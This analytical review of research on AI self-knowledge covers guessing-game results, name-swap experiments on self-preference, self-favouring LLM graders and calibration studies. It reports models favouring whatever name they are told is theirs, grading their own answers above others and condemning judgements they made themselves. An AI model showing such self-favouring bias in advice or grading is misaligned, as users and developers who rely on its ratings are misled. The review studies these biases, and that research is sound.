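Claude Sonnet 4's guesses averaged 7.74, which implies that it expected an average of 11.6. If it corrected that expectation to 7.74, it would guess 5.2. Its copies would do the same, so the correction would have to continue to 0.

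This calculation needs several assumptions:

- The group is large. With ten players, the expected average would be 1.56m instead of 1.5m.
- "Like you" means exact copies that receive the same prompt, and not just similar models.
- The model aims at the target it expects, and its varying guesses are noise around a single strategy.

The last assumption fails for models like GPT-4.1, which usually guessed 0 in this version but sometimes guessed higher. Its usual guess was perfectly consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 is a better case because its median of 8 is close to its average.

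People fail the same check. Nagel's players guessed 36.7 on average, which implies that they expected the others to average about 55. The level-k model includes this mistake, because it assumes that each player expects the others to reason one step less. The result therefore isn't evidence of a defect specific to AI. But if the models took "like you" to mean copies of themselves, it suggests that those with guesses above 0 weren't using accurate information about how their copies play. The models that guessed 0 pass the check, but they would also pass if they had only memorised the textbook answer.

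Models can get some of the missing information from experience. In Kader and Lee's experiment, groups of 11 players, all running on the same model, played ten rounds of the game and saw the average after each one. With enough of this feedback, even the weaker models moved to deeper levels of reasoning.

### Retrieving a level of play

A model could also produce Kim's pattern without reasoning from a belief. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models solve famous games by recalling and recombining solutions from their training text. People fall short of the theoretical answer because they have to compute it with limited time and attention, but a model that has read the solution can skip the computation.

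In the later working draft, Teo proposes that models retrieve a level of play for each type of game. Some of the Qwen 2.5 models' guesses do look more like stored answers than calculations. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every level of randomness, with almost no variation. That number is 100 × (2/3)², which appears in the standard derivation of the equilibrium. A smaller model guessed about 0.9 when Teo stored its parameters at four-bit precision and 44.5 at eight-bit precision, a difference probably too large to reflect a changed opinion of the other players.

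Teo's categories are types of game, and Teo didn't test whether the idea extends to types of opponent. Kim's results are fairly consistent with models storing a number for each opponent label, since 15 of the 28 models had a median between 20 and 22 against humans and 13 had a median of 0 against other AIs. This explanation fits several Claude models less well, because their medians of 8 or 9 against other AIs aren't familiar answers to the game.

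Another reason for caution, which Teo notes, is that larger models in a different study did defect in the last round of a repeated game, as a model that works backwards from the end would. The draft also describes behaviour and leaves open what happens inside the models. Alekseenko and colleagues partly disguised the two-thirds game as a television contest in which players put stones into a pot, and most models still guessed much lower against high scorers than against low scorers. Recall of the game's name can't explain that, though a model could easily recognise the game from its rules.

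### What is left for the self-knowledge reading

Retrieval by label can explain why models play differently against humans and AIs. It explains the further drop against "AI models like you" less well, because the label "AI" is the same in both prompts. Human writing contains plenty of claims about how logical computers are, but Claude Opus 4 could not have learned from any text how "AI models like you" would play this game when "you" meant Claude Opus 4. The model had to fill in "you" with something, possibly information about itself. This is the best available reply to Kim.

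Alekseenko and colleagues told every model that its opponents had the same abilities as it did, yet the models still guessed between 23 and 31 against low scorers. So telling a model that it resembles its opponents doesn't automatically send its guess to 0, as it might if the model took similarity only as a sign that its opponents were predictable. This lends some support to the view that the guess also depends on what the model takes itself to be.

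But a cue about oneself can change behaviour without any judgement about rationality. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each decides how many of its 10 points to put into a shared pot. They told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players had instructions to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if told it was playing itself than if told it was playing another AI. When both had selfish instructions, it contributed 3.0 points more.

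Those differences shrank to 0.5 points less and 0.1 points more after Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and stopped asking for reasoning. Kim's further drop averages only about one point and was measured with a single prompt wording, so it could be just as sensitive to changes in the prompt.

The wording of Kim's prompts isn't entirely clear. The methods section gives it as "other AI models" and "AI models like you", while the results section adds "advanced" to both. If the methods section is correct, the word "advanced" can't explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite guessed higher against its own kind. The word "other" also implies that the model is itself an AI, so both prompts contain some self-reference.

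Explanations of the game often justify choosing 0 by assuming that everyone else reasons exactly as the reader does. A model that has learned this argument may also follow it more often after reading "like you", without using any view of its own ability.

If the drop came from accurate self-knowledge, models that reason less deeply than other AIs should guess higher against models like themselves. In Kim's table, nine of the 28 models had mean guesses against other AIs above the overall average of 8.6, which makes them the shallower players in the group. Seven of those nine guessed lower still when the prompt included "like you". GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker player, went from 14.4 to 9.0, one of the largest drops in the study.

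That looks more like a habit of ranking oneself highly than like self-knowledge. However, GPT-4 Turbo came out well before most of the other models in the study. The AIs described in its training data were mostly weaker, so its high ranking of itself may have been correct relative to them.

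## Does a model's good opinion of itself follow the model or the name it is given?

A model's habit of ranking itself highly could depend on its network or on the name it is given, which normally go together. GPT-4o, for example, is a particular network, and on the public chat page OpenAI also tells it that it is ChatGPT. Researchers can separate the two by giving the network a false name. If GPT-4o still prefers GPT after someone tells it that it is Gemini, its opinion follows the network, but if it switches to Gemini, its opinion follows the name. This test is the reverse of damaging a model's reasoning while leaving its name alone, and it is far easier because it takes only one line of text.

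Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, did this as part of 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries to eight models.

### Pairing names with good and bad words

Their main task resembles the word-association tests psychologists use to study implicit bias in people. The model sees two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a shuffled list of eight good words ("love", "peace", "smart") and eight bad ones ("hate", "war", "dumb"). It must write one of the names after each word. A good word paired with the model's real name counts as 1, as does a bad word paired with the rival's. The opposite pairings count as 0. The score is the average, so 1 means the model's real name got all the good words and the rival's got all the bad ones, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 means no preference.

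Lehr and colleagues first ran 80 chats for each pair of names on the public chat pages. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all preferred themselves, with scores between 0.867 and 0.984. These figures leave out some chats, mostly ones in which Claude gave its own name to every word and wrote that it was avoiding attaching negative words to a competitor. With those chats included, Claude's score against Gemini falls from 0.934 to 0.862.

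They then repeated the test on GPT-4o through its API, which lets software send text to the model directly. The preference vanished, with GPT-4o scoring 0.513 against Claude and 0.527 against Gemini over 240 chats per pair. The likely cause is that the public page's system prompt opens by telling the model it is ChatGPT, while the API adds no such line. Without that line, GPT-4o often accepted the suggestion that it was Claude.

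GPT-4o still took sides in those chats. Against Gemini, it favoured GPT in 125 chats, Gemini in 114 and neither in one, an almost even split. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.475, close to the maximum of about 0.5, so in most chats the model must have given nearly all the good words to one name and nearly all the bad words to the other. The task seems to encourage this all-or-nothing sorting, which may make the effects look stronger than they are. A score near 0 or 1 shows a consistent preference, but even a very slight preference could produce it.

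### Changing the name

Lehr and colleagues next added one line to the system prompt. When the line identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, the score against Gemini rose to 0.943. When the line identified GPT-4o as Gemini Flash, the score dropped to 0.002, and the model favoured Gemini in all 240 chats. All scores below measure preference for the model's real name.

| Model | Rival | Told its real name | Told it was the rival |
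| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | Kingo (invented) | 0.923 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Kingo (invented) | 0.915 | 0.055 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen | 0.643 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Llama | 0.991 | 0.318 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Mistral | 0.958 | 0.606 |
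| Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek | 0.913 | 0.393 |

The false name lowered the score in every row but didn't always reverse the preference. DeepSeek still slightly favoured itself. When Gemini was told it was ChatGPT, its score of 0.556 was not significantly different from 0.5.

Another version of the task helps explain the Gemini result. Lehr and colleagues replaced the good and bad words with words like "I" and "mine" or "they" and "theirs", to see which name a model treated as its own. When told it was Claude, Gemini almost always gave the "me" words to Claude. When told it was ChatGPT, it divided them fairly evenly between ChatGPT and Gemini, with a score of 0.444 for its real name. Its preference had also shifted less under the ChatGPT name than under the Claude name, as one would expect if a model favors whatever it treats as "me".

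### Familiar names and mentioned names

Kingo is an invented model from an invented company, Ramp AI, so nothing in the training text could have given it a good reputation. Yet both models strongly preferred Kingo once they were told they were Kingo. GPT-4o also gave Ramp AI all the good words and OpenAI all the bad ones in every chat. This is good evidence that the effect involves more than a preference for familiar names.

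If a name benefits just from appearing in the prompt, an effect psychologists call priming, then "You are not ChatGPT" should help GPT about as much as "You are ChatGPT" does. Lehr and colleagues tried three wordings of the denial, with mixed results. GPT-4o scored 0.418 when told it was not ChatGPT but a different prominent model, and 0.771 when told it was not Gemini but a different prominent model. With only two names to choose from, it seems to have identified its own by elimination.

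The pattern reversed when the prompt denied the model's identity without adding that it was a different model. GPT-4o scored 0.504 when told it wasn't ChatGPT and 0.378 when told it wasn't Gemini, so the name in the prompt did get a small boost. Gemini showed the same reversal. Lehr and colleagues allow that priming and identity may both play a part, with identity usually the stronger. That seems fair, since no denial moved the scores nearly as far as telling GPT-4o who it was.

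Gemini 2.0 Flash had a preference that did stay with the network. It favoured the name Gemini under all six denials, even when the prompt said that it wasn't Gemini, with scores from 0.711 to 0.870. It may have learned during training that it belongs to Google, or absorbed a favourable impression of the name, but neither would give it knowledge of its own abilities.

Reputation also affects how models rate people connected with them. Even when told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o preferred Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to OpenAI's Sam Altman, with a score of 0.380 for Altman. Telling it that it was Gemini lowered this score to 0.090, so the assigned name changed the strength of the preference but didn't create it.

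### Is the model only playing a part?

Lehr and colleagues reject the explanation that a model told it is Gemini is just playing a role and praises itself because it assumes Gemini would. They offer two pieces of evidence.

First, they added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". They argue that a model that was only playing a role should switch to the new one, but the preferences mostly survived. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.943 to 0.835 when it was given its real name, and stayed near 0 when it was told it was Gemini. Gemini's scores didn't change significantly.

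Second, Lehr and colleagues removed the system prompt, so the models had no role to play, and replaced the model names with pronouns. GPT-4o scored 0.999 for favoring "I", "me" and "myself" over "they", "not me" and "other", while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.780. They conclude that models already associate "me" with "good", and that the name they are given determines where they direct that association.

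The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the instruction left the name in place. A model could be playing a ChatGPT that considers itself neutral but still favours itself, as many people do. The task also leaves little room for neutrality, since the model must give a name after every word and is asked not to answer randomly. A model can comply with the instruction by refusing, and GPT-4o refused 91 times in one version of this test and 65 times in another.

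The pronoun result is more useful, but "me" in a message from a user doesn't have to refer to the model. People may write "me" near good words more often than "them". Lehr and colleagues suggest that the association may come from pretraining.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar problem in research on deception. Models readily play roles, so a false statement may be part of an act. But a prompt can also appear to change what a model believes, and then the statement may be better described as honest. A line like "You are Gemini Flash" could lead a model to play a role or change what it believes, and the scores don't show which.

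Whether GPT-4o was acting or had accepted a new identity makes little difference to the dispute about self-knowledge, however. Its network was the same when it scored 0.943 as when it scored 0.002, so in either case its preference between the two names can't have come from information about which model was better.

### Job candidates and medical chatbots

Sorting words has no consequences, so Lehr and colleagues also asked for advice on three realistic decisions. In one, a job candidate praised one model and dismissed another. In the others, a company was offering security software or a medical chatbot that ran on one model instead of its rival. GPT-4o gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better:

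| What GPT-4o rated | Told it was ChatGPT | Told it was Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate who praised GPT | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| Candidate who praised Gemini | 4.98 | 5.12 |
| Security software running on GPT | 5.74 | 5.60 |
| Security software running on Gemini | 5.62 | 5.88 |
| Medical chatbot running on GPT | 4.77 | 4.57 |
| Medical chatbot running on Gemini | 4.61 | 5.12 |

All three preferences reversed when the name changed. The full set of comparisons also included Claude as a rival and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the adviser. Across that set, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 cases. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its cases and Gemini in 8 of 12. In one case the prompt gave Gemini its real name, but it still rated a medical chatbot that ran on Claude as safer than one that ran on Gemini.

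Most of these gaps are under a quarter of a point, far smaller than the near-total reversals in the word task. Lehr and colleagues point out that models use only a narrow part of such scales, so small gaps can still determine which option is rated higher. If one rating of each option were picked at random, the option matching the assigned identity would have the higher rating about 66 percent of the time. In the six cases where they instructed the models to be neutral, this rate fell only from 66.1 to 64.9 percent.

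### Does it hold for newer models?

Lehr and colleagues chose older models for the false-name experiments partly because models that reason before answering could nearly always identify their own family without help. Such a model might still identify itself correctly after being given a false name.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used labels that named no model. They had ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 and then rate sets of choices from 1 to 7. Each set was labelled "your own selection" or "another language model", and the label was false half the time. The "own" label raised ratings from all ten models, by an average of 0.43 points, while actually having made the selection raised them by only 0.02.

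The near-zero effect of true authorship is less informative than it seems, because Chae and colleagues deliberately paired sets that the same model had rated about equally without labels. This pairing doesn't weaken the evidence for the label's effect, which also appeared when the models rated research proposals. There, the "own" label raised ratings for novelty but slightly lowered them for feasibility, whereas a simple rule that "mine is better" would have raised both.

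Real names may matter less to newer models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models rank one another's answers to doctors' questions. Each tended to favour its own answers even when it couldn't see who had written them. Adding the names weakened this tendency slightly, by about a tenth of a place in a ranking of eight. A judge that doesn't know it is GPT-5.6 Sol can't use that name to recognise its own answers, but it can still respond to the label "your own".

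A model may also recognise that it has a conflict of interest. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) gave Claude models decisions in which one option was connected to the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it was allowed more reasoning, mainly because it more often declined to judge its own option. This makes it a fairer judge, but does not mean that its view of itself is more accurate.

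Models also vary a lot in how much they favour their own maker. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measures whether models go easier on their own company's controversies, and its estimate of this effect is almost six times as large for Grok 4.20 as for GPT-4o or GPT-5.5. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models responded to posts that sometimes tagged an AI company by estimating the chance that language models will lead to human-level AI. GPT-5.5's estimate was no higher when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 4 percent lower when it tagged Google. So a model that shows self-preference in the word task doesn't necessarily favour its maker in other tasks.

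### From liking a name to rating one's reasoning

These experiments offer another explanation for the further drop in Kim's guessing game when the opponents were "AI models like you". A stereotype about AI in general couldn't easily explain that drop. But if models associate "me" with "good" and "smart" before they are given a name, the words "like you" could improve their opinion of the opponents without adding any information about how those opponents reason. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

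Name swaps can't rule out self-knowledge, because they never change the model's ability. GPT-4o might have accurate information about its ability and credit that ability to whatever name it is given, in which case it would be wrong only about its name. But GPT-4o applied "love" and "peace" to itself as readily as "smart", and no information about its reasoning could justify that.

Lehr and colleagues came closest to asking about rationality in a version of the task that used words about competence, such as "accurate", "reliable", "intelligent" and "precise". GPT-4o scored 0.994 when told it was ChatGPT and 0.000 when told it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 0.975 to 0.292 when its assigned name changed. Scores for these words followed the assigned name as closely as scores for the other words did.

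Even so, a model can put "intelligent" after one name instead of another without estimating how well either model reasons, while Kim's game requires something like that estimate. The same model can get different results on the two tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred "me" to "them" without being given a name, but its median guesses in Kim's game showed no sign of ranking its own kind above other AIs.

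## Whose standard of rationality is the model applying?

A model with no bias toward its own name could also rate itself highly if the standard it applies happens to suit the way it reasons. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people. In a College Board survey of a million high school students in 1976 and 1977, 70 percent rated themselves above average in leadership and 2 percent below. On getting along with others, 60 percent placed themselves in the top 10 percent, and a quarter in the top 1 percent. *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, 1989, reprinted 2012) cites the survey as an extreme case of the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above their peers.

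### Standards that favour whoever holds them

One explanation for why people rate themselves favourably is that most traits are vague, which lets people define each one by their own strengths. In experiments, people rated themselves more favourably on traits that could describe a wide variety of behaviour. Their self-ratings fell when they had to use a list of criteria that someone else had written. *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995) gives punctuality as an example of a clear trait, on which people show no noticeable bias.

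Suppose one of three drivers is the most cautious, another has the quickest reactions and the third parks best. If each thinks their own strength is what makes a good driver, all three will call themselves the best, and each will be right by their own definition. People do seem to define traits differently. In five studies, *Idiosyncratic trait definitions* (McElwee and Dunning, 1995) found that people who rated themselves differently on a trait such as dominance also associated it with different behaviour.

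Self-esteem explains some of this. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman told 32 students they would take part in a mock therapy session, half as therapists and half as observers. The students then read about a successful therapist and rated how much each of six characteristics, such as being tall or the youngest child, had helped her succeed. Only those who expected to play a therapist gave higher ratings to the characteristics they shared with her.

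But a standard can be self-serving without any wish to feel good. The same paper points out that people who learn to drive in a large city face different demands from people who learn in the countryside, so each group picks up its own idea of good driving and tries to live up to it. Something similar could happen in a model even if it has no self-esteem to protect, since the same training shapes both its reasoning and its idea of good reasoning.

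Vague definitions aren't the only reason people rate themselves above average. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, a replication with 756 participants, confirmed that people rate themselves above average at easy things and below average at hard ones. Spelling out an easy or a difficult version of each ability made the descriptions less ambiguous to participants, but they still rated themselves above average on the easy versions. Moore and Small (2007) suggest that people know more about themselves than about others, so when they do unusually well or badly, they reasonably assume that others are less exceptional. That would explain some of the effect. An inflated self-rating can therefore occur even with a clear definition, and it doesn't prove that the standard was self-serving.

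### What counts as rational

Rationality is the kind of trait that raters may define in a way that flatters themselves. *On being better than average in values* reports that earlier research found the strongest better-than-average effects for attributes that are subjective, abstract, moral, socially desirable or personally important. "Rational" is abstract and desirable, and experts use it in several senses, including playing the equilibrium, choosing the option with the highest expected value, having preferences that don't contradict one another, being well calibrated, and beating one's actual opponents.

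The same person can meet one of these standards and fail another. Someone who always takes a sure $40 over a coin toss for $100 or nothing has consistent preferences but fails the expected-value test, because the toss is worth $50 on average. A forecaster who is right 60 percent of the time and claims 60 percent confidence is better calibrated than one who is right 90 percent of the time and claims to be certain, though most people would rather consult the second.

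The guessing game can even reverse a ranking. Suppose three players each join a group like Nagel's, where the average guess was 36.7, so the winning number was about 24.5. The table ignores each player's small effect on the average.

| Player | Average expected | Guess | Distance from equilibrium | Distance from the best reply to their own expectation | Error in the expectation | Distance from the winning number |
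| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| Ben | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Cal | 50 | 25 | 25 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 0.5 |

Ana is the most rational of the three by the equilibrium standard, but she is the least successful. Cal comes closest to winning, even though his forecast is poor and his guess is inconsistent with it. He expects an average of 50, so he should guess 33.3. Ben forecasts the average most accurately and chooses the correct guess for his forecast, but he finishes second. Each of them could claim to be the most rational by defining rationality as what they did best.

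Anyone testing a model also has to choose among these standards. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines tests from six fields, including psychology, economics and game theory. In its guessing game, copies of one model play each other and are scored on how close their guesses are to the equilibrium. This measure is sensible when the players are copies, but with human opponents it would rank Ana first.

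The benchmark also includes several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a single round, defecting always earns a player a higher payoff, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Zhou and colleagues count defection as rational when there is only one round. When the game has no end, they score models by the payoffs they achieve, which rewards cooperation. Game theory can justify both scoring methods, because cooperation can also be an equilibrium when the game never ends, but a model that always cooperates will look irrational in the single-round game and rational in the endless one.

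Some of the other tests are questionnaires, such as the Need for Cognition scale, which asks people how much they enjoy thinking. The benchmark converts the model's answers into a rationality score. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models, especially larger ones, are highly rational overall, but a model can raise its score on these questionnaires just by describing itself as thoughtful. Blandfort and Pawar found that this kind of self-description is a poor guide to what models do.

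When a model in Kim's study guessed 0 against AIs, it treated them as rational in Ana's sense. If a model rates AIs as more rational than people, it may therefore only be predicting that AIs will play closer to the textbook strategy.

### When models grade their own answers

Developers often use models to grade other models' answers because human graders are slow and expensive. A model that grades its own answer alongside others often prefers its own, and researchers have proposed three main explanations. The model may recognise its own writing. It may prefer any text it finds predictable, which would include its own. Or its answer may be better than the others.

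The first two explanations date from 2024. Panickssery and colleagues showed that models could recognise their own text and tended to choose it. Wataoka and colleagues proposed the explanation based on predictability. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes it in terms of perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. If that explanation is right, a grader should favour an equally predictable answer from another source just as much as its own, so its preference would not depend on knowing who wrote the answer.

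Researchers need an independent measure of quality to rule out the third explanation. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three other models as reference judges. It found that self-preference depended partly on the answers' style and the data used in the grader's later training, and that changing either could reduce it. This suggests that much of the preference is a matter of taste.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The paper treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point of each other. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and equally good ones from other models. It judged each pair in both orders, and a choice counted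 only if it was the same both times.

Yang and colleagues then subtracted a baseline. They took pairs in which other models had written both answers, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and measured how often the grader chose it. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 |
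| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60% | 42% | +18 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50% | 40% | +10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 27% | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no reliable difference. Llama 3.2 3B is one of the three, but it wasn't a fair judge, because its choices almost always changed when the answers swapped places.

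The nine negative results are hard to explain by predictability alone. If a model's own writing were always the most predictable to it, and graders always rewarded predictable text, every competent grader should have favoured its own answers. A model that recognises its own answer might mark it up, or might mark it down because its training discouraged self-praise, but the comparisons don't show whether any model recognised its own answers. A simpler possibility is that some models grade by a standard their own writing doesn't meet.

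Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general preferences, such as a liking for long answers, but it probably doesn't. A grader that always picks the longer answer will choose the target in about half of the baseline pairs, because the target there is arbitrary. If that grader also writes the longest answers, it will choose its own every time and score 50 points above the baseline without recognising them as its own. The scores therefore measure how well a model's preferences fit its own style, whatever the reason for the fit.

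"Equally good" also depends on the judgment of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.66. Three human experts agreed with the resulting classification in about 80 percent of deliberately difficult cases, which is decent support for it. However, the 20 models included two from the Gemma family, which Google makes along with Gemini, and graders may favour related models too. Tech Times describes a problem called preference leakage, in which a grader rewards a model that learned from the grader's output or belongs to the same family. Such a grader applies a standard that favours related models as well as itself, so a high mark for its own answer is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

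More capable models weren't reliably fairer. Yang and colleagues use the term "Machiavellian Judges" for models that can tell good answers from bad but still favour their own. The models' choices give no evidence of the strategy this name implies, because a model that merely preferred its own style would make the same choices.

Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average by having graders choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. This looks similar to the finding that people rate themselves less favorably when given fixed criteria. However, the paper describes the original procedure both as simply naming the better answer and as scoring each answer on the same five qualities, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from the criteria or from comparing the answers directly.

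### Condemning a judgement like one's own

A model whose taste doesn't fit its own writing acts by one standard and judges by another. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) looked for this kind of split in reasoning about probability. They ran five experiments with over 5,000 trials on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared the results with an earlier study of people by Cao and colleagues.

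In one task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. It is then told that one of the two, say the woman, recently performed surgery, and it revises its estimate. It also estimates how many doctors and nurses of that person's sex perform surgery. This lets the researchers calculate what the revised estimate should have been under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

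Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the initial odds that the woman is the doctor are 1 to 2, and that doctors are 50 times as likely as nurses to have operated. Learning that she operated multiplies her odds by 50, to 25 to 1, or about 96 percent. If the man had operated instead, his odds would have gone from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1, or about 99 percent. The same evidence leaves the man slightly more likely to be the doctor because his initial odds were higher.

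Both models moved their estimates in the right direction and came close to the correct answers. In another task, the models were told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and then they rated "Person X", who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. Both models rated this person unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent. To check whether one model would do both things in a single conversation, Vitali and Banaji had it estimate probabilities about a pilot and a flight attendant, complete some unrelated tasks, and then rate Person X. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on each of the four qualities, and Claude's was 1. People's medians were 3 to 4.

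In a separate experiment, each rater could send Person X up to 30 cents. Half the time, Person X said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. The ratings are averages across the four qualities.

| Rater | Rating if X favoured the man | Rating if X said "equally likely" | Cents sent if X favoured the man | Cents sent if X said "equally likely" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
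| People | 2.5 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 14.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 15 |

Vitali and Banaji call the models hypocritical because they condemned Person X for a judgement that the models had made themselves. The models' estimates complicate this charge. In at least 99 percent of trials in the hospital task, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0. If no nurse performs surgery, anyone who has performed it must be a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally certain to be doctors. Person X was therefore wrong by the models' own figures. In a pilot experiment, both models also said every time that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors, so they were condemning someone who disagreed with them about that case.

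The models used sex as evidence before they knew who had operated. Claude's median estimate that the man was the doctor was about 67 percent, and GPT-4o's was 73 percent. Their later estimates also didn't always follow their own figures. When Claude first estimated how many nurses operate, it then gave a 100 percent probability, in all 210 trials, that the person who had operated was the doctor. When the question about nurses came last, its median was 95 percent, which still leaves some room for the starting odds to matter, and so for Person X to be right.

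Even if Person X was wrong, the error was small, and the lowest possible marks for intelligence and fairness seem disproportionate. The models were just as harsh when Person X made similar claims about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. People judged these claims less harshly, and their ratings of the one about construction workers weren't reliably negative. Amateurs do sometimes pour concrete, so the evidence is less conclusive and the proportion of men in the trade could matter more. The models seem to have reacted to the kind of claim, with little regard for how good the statistics behind it were.

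A rater might also suspect that Person X was prejudiced, since Person X gave no reasons. Vitali and Banaji reply that the same model had just made an equivalent judgement. But a model can give a percentage when asked for one and still judge that a stranger who makes a similar claim may be prejudiced. The experiments also never had the models rate their own answers. The models might have rated those just as harshly, which would have been consistent. The results are therefore better evidence of a gap between how models act and how they judge than of a gap between how they treat themselves and others.

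That gap is a problem for any self-assessment. The models used what they had learned about men and women in different jobs to estimate probabilities, but when they rated a person, they seem to have applied a norm against generalising about the sexes, which developers have good reasons to train into them. GPT-4o applied that norm in its ratings but hardly at all in its payments. A model asked how rational it is may answer by the standard it uses for judging people, without checking whether its own reasoning meets that standard.

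## Can models tell what they are able to do?

A test with known answers provides a clear standard for checking a model's self-assessment, because each answer is right or wrong regardless of what the model thinks. If the self-assessment is based on self-knowledge, it should match the model's results on the test. Researchers have found that models judge themselves moderately well on single questions. Models seem to judge their overall ability badly, but there is little evidence on this.

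### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 80 percent sure of each of 50 answers and gets 40 right is well calibrated. Discrimination is whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model can have either without the other.

Suppose two models each get 70 out of 100 questions right. Model A reports 70 percent confidence in every answer. Model B reports 99 percent confidence in every right answer and 90 percent in every wrong one.

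| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 70% | 96.3% |
| Answers that are right | 70% | 70% |
| Average calibration error | 0 points | 27.7 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Calibration error is the gap between confidence and the share of right answers at each level of confidence, averaged over all answers. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

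Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find its mistakes, while Model B is badly overconfident, yet a user who doubted every answer below 95 percent would catch all of its mistakes. Discrimination is also better evidence of self-knowledge, because a developer could train a model that is right 70 percent of the time to report 70 percent confidence in every answer, and it would look well calibrated until its abilities changed.

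Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. They also trained models to estimate the probability that they knew an answer before proposing one. This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of tasks, and calibration declined most.

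More recent models have looked rather like Model B. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) compares models' predictions of success on single-step tasks with their actual results. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The experiment left out extended reasoning because a reasoning model can solve a single-step task before it gives its estimate.

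*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that in most models, other self-ratings predict failure better than confidence does, and that adding a rating of effort to confidence usually improves the prediction most. But an effort rating may reflect the task more than the model, and the same could be true of confidence.

### Would an outsider predict the same?

Almost anyone would expect a model to make more mistakes about an obscure medieval battle than about the capital of France. A model could therefore separate the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong fairly well just by noticing which ones look hard. To check for this, researchers can ask a second model to predict the first one's success. If the second model predicts equally well, the first model's confidence needn't involve any information about itself.

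The comparison works best when each model predicts both its own success and the other's. A model that is simply a better forecaster will predict both more accurately, but if each model predicts its own success more accurately than the other does, that suggests self-knowledge.

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this design in 2022, using two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining text. Each model gave higher estimates of its own success on questions it got right than on questions the other got right. The researchers then trained each model to predict both models' results. Both predicted the first model's results equally well, but the second model predicted its own results better than the first did. This is weak evidence either way, because it would be odd if only one of two such similar models had information about itself.

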